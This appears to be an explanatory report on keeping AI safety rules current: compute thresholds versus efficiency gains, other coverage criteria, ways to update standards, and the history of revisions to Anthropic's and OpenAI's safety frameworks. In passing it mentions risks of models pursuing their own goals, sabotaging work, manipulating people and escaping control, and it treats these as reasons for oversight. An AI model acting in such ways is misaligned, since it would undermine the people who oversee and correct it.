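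Some clauses in a standard go out of date faster than others. A duty to keep dated test records will make as much sense in 2032 as it does now, while a named biology test may be useful for only a year. Putting both in a document that a committee can only revise as a whole is therefore wasteful.

### What a compute threshold misses after two years

A compute threshold stays the same while developers learn to get more from each operation. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency as a hypothetical example. That is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, who put the gain for language models at a little under threefold a year over the previous decade.

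At that threefold yearly rate, a developer needs only a ninth of the computation to match the same model after two years. The table also shows a slower rate and a much faster one. The ninefold row shows the yearly gain if the threefold pace doubled, because two years of improvement would then take one.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | Computation that now matches an old 10²⁵ model | Computation that now matches an old 10²⁶ model |
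|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

If training efficiency triples each year, a new model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ two years earlier. California's 10²⁶ limit would not cover new models between those two figures, and the EU's 10²⁵ limit would not cover those between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Developers can also make a model more capable than its training computation suggests by training a small model on a large model's answers, or by using more computation on each question after training.

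A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up. But after six years of threefold annual gains, the 10²⁶ threshold would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³, and the law would cover far more developers, many of them small. That may be right if the concern is help with biological weapons, which is no less dangerous when more companies can provide it. It makes less sense if the law is intended to cover only the leading companies, or if defences have improved. Legislators therefore need to say whether a threshold should track a fixed level of danger or the most advanced systems of the day.

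### Alternatives to computing power

Other criteria avoid this problem but have gaps of their own.

| Criterion | When a developer knows it is covered | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Efficient models and small ones trained on a larger model's answers |
| Capability | After testing | Models whose tests underestimate them |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
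| Number of users | After release | Models that only the developer's staff use |
| Designation by a regulator | When the regulator decides | Models the regulator hasn't heard about |

Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but measuring it relies on tests that become less useful over time, and developers that want to avoid the rules have a reason to test less thoroughly. Revenue is easy to check and is a good guide to who can afford an audit. The number of users suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not biological attacks, which need only one user.

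The EU AI Act uses several criteria to decide which models pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, including after an alert from the scientific panel, and it may consider the model's capabilities and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and six months after a designation it can ask the Commission to reconsider. These rules are flexible, but the Commission has to learn about a model before designating it.

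Computing power is still the most practical place to start, because developers can plan for it before they spend any money. A low threshold could trigger only a short notification and a basic set of tests. The test results would determine whether the heavier duties apply, and designation could cover models that this process misses.

### Six ways to update a standard

The methods below differ most in who makes the decision and how much warning companies get.

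| Method | Who decides | Speed | What protects companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal in law, detail in an annex or code | Legislators set the goal; an agency or experts write the detail | Months or years | The goal stays the same |
| Scheduled review | The standards body or the legislature | Every one to five years, plus drafting | Known dates and a consultation |
| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, plus three to six months for objections | The law limits what the Commission may change |
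| Review after an incident | A regulator or legislature | Weeks to start, often much longer to finish | Little, unless the law sets a procedure |
| Expiry date | The legislature | A fixed date | Certainty about when, but not about what follows |
| Continuous versions | The organisation that owns the document | Days to months | Dated copies and a rule about which one applies |

The AI Act requires model evaluations but leaves the test protocols to other documents. This goal should last for years, but whoever writes those protocols can make the requirement much stricter or easier to meet than legislators expected.

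Scheduled reviews ensure that somebody looks at a standard's text, but any revision comes afterwards. ISO's members review each international standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028 unless the committee acts sooner. If a revision then takes as long as the original did, the new edition will appear in early 2032, more than eight years after the first. The average age of the content would be more than seven years.

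Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. It has to consider whether companies could tell in advance that a new definition covers them. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and it can ignore the department's recommendations. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code of practice, particularly as new standards emerge, but the Act sets no interval for them.

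Delegated acts partly solve this problem by letting the Commission change a technical detail without reopening the whole law. The Act allows it to alter the 10²⁵ limit this way when algorithms or hardware improve. The Commission can still delay a change for political reasons, since companies newly covered by a lower limit would have a reason to lobby against it.

Incidents draw attention that scheduled reviews rarely get. Newsom ordered California's review in September 2026 after the attacks by AI agents, and the report came out in November. But officials who revise a standard after an accident tend to concentrate on that accident, and a rule written after a break-in may do little about biological weapons. Revising only after incidents also means waiting for something to go wrong. A better trigger would be an early sign of trouble, such as several models scoring above 90% on a required test.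 The standard could then give the organization that owns it six months to replace the test.

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether a rule still makes sense, but it can also let a good rule lapse by accident. In 2025 an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks because Congress hadn't renewed it in time. An expiry date is safer for a specific test than for the duty to test. If the specific test expired without a replacement, the developer would still have to test, and would have to choose a method and justify it.

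Continuously updated standards, such as Singapore's framework, are the fastest to revise, but they can leave an auditor unsure which text a company was supposed to follow at a given time. The standard's owner can avoid this by keeping every dated version online and stating that the one in force on the day an AI system is released applies. Epoch AI does something similar for its test software, numbering each change and noting whether it expects the change to affect scores.

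### Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Company safety frameworks are the most frequently revised documents in the field. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. Frequent revision keeps the policy current, but a company that can easily change its own rules can also relax them just before they would restrict it.

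A revision weakens a framework if an equally dangerous model would face fewer requirements afterwards. The weakening may still be justified, for example if the old requirement was useless. Most of Anthropic's larger revisions weaken the framework in some ways and strengthen it in others.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest gap between full assessments rose from three months to six | Looser | Teams were rushing their tests |
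| May 2025 | The security standard then coming into use no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they added little risk |
| February 2026 | The commitment to pause disappeared | Looser | A company that paused alone would let less careful rivals lead |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter | The public should see the company's reasoning and progress |
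| April 2026 | A separate trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve outside reviewers | Tighter | None in the list of changes |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all those with regular clearance, see unredacted risk reports | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from a public report | Tighter | It was already doing so |

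The first change followed a small breach. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It argued that the extra days produced better tests. That is plausible, but the company could have kept the limit and allowed short, published extensions.

The February 2026 rewrite was far more important. Earlier versions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now says it can't make that commitment alone. Its argument matches the two-company example, where a developer that tests while its rival skips testing gets the worst result. It also says the strongest security it had in mind, enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, may be impossible without government help.

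Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first critical of the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They also found that the rewrite left existing safeguards in place and weakened only future ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their main worries are that Anthropic still largely grades itself, and that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

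The timing of one change is more suspicious. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model hadn't reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable new models, and it published one that same day. The public still got much of the analysis, but Anthropic no longer had to make its case when a model reached the lower threshold.

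By November Anthropic had also said that it had met the higher threshold. It made the statement in a securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), and based it on what it expected from future models. The company's report on its latest model, dated a day before the filing, said that the model itself hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

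This episode may support one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic itself announced the crossing when the consequences were milder. A single case can't prove that the softer rule led to the disclosure, and an admission is less valuable if it has few consequences.

### Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

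The first version of OpenAI's safety framework dates from December 2023. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the areas it tracks most closely from four to three by dropping persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with that danger through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

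OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version focused more sharply on the most important risks and had stronger requirements for reducing them. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that the first version's top level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. It is hard to see why that would no longer count as severe.

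Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the first version assessed the risk left after safeguards, while the second classifies a model's capabilities before safeguards are applied. More significantly, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if any rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

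In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices meet legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's code. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the four kinds of risk in the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. A company can drop a risk from its voluntary framework at any time, but must still cover it if the law or a code it has signed requires that.

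### Making it harder to weaken a framework quietly

Readers need to see what has changed in a revised standard. Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online and explains each revision, and its archive of safety goals preserves their original wording and target dates. It links to marked-up comparisons for most of its minor updates, but not for versions 2.0 or 3.0, which made the biggest changes. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a table showing whether the company has kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would be more useful.

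Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. SB 53 is looser, giving developers until 30 days after a material change to publish it. A better rule would let a company tighten its framework immediately but require it to publish a weaker version 30 days before that version took effect. Models already in testing would stay under the old rules, so that a company couldn't rewrite a limit after seeing a bad result.

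Finally, somebody outside management should approve any weakening of a standard. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, which is better than leaving the decision to executives, but the board also has to think about competitors and shareholders. A regulator or an independent reviewer could assess only whether an equally dangerous model would face fewer requirements and, if so, whether the evidence justifies it. Developers might object that this would discourage them from making improvements. To avoid this, they could be allowed to replace a test that is no longer useful without approval if they ran the old and new tests once on the same model and published both results.

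Alder, the invented developer, set its limit at a doubling of untrained people's success at planning a biological attack. Suppose an evaluator found that Alder's model raised success from 10% to 24%. Without these rules, Alder could change "doubles" to "triples", call this an update based on its latest research, and release the model the next day. A notice period and an outside reviewer would require it to explain first why it now considered 24% safe.
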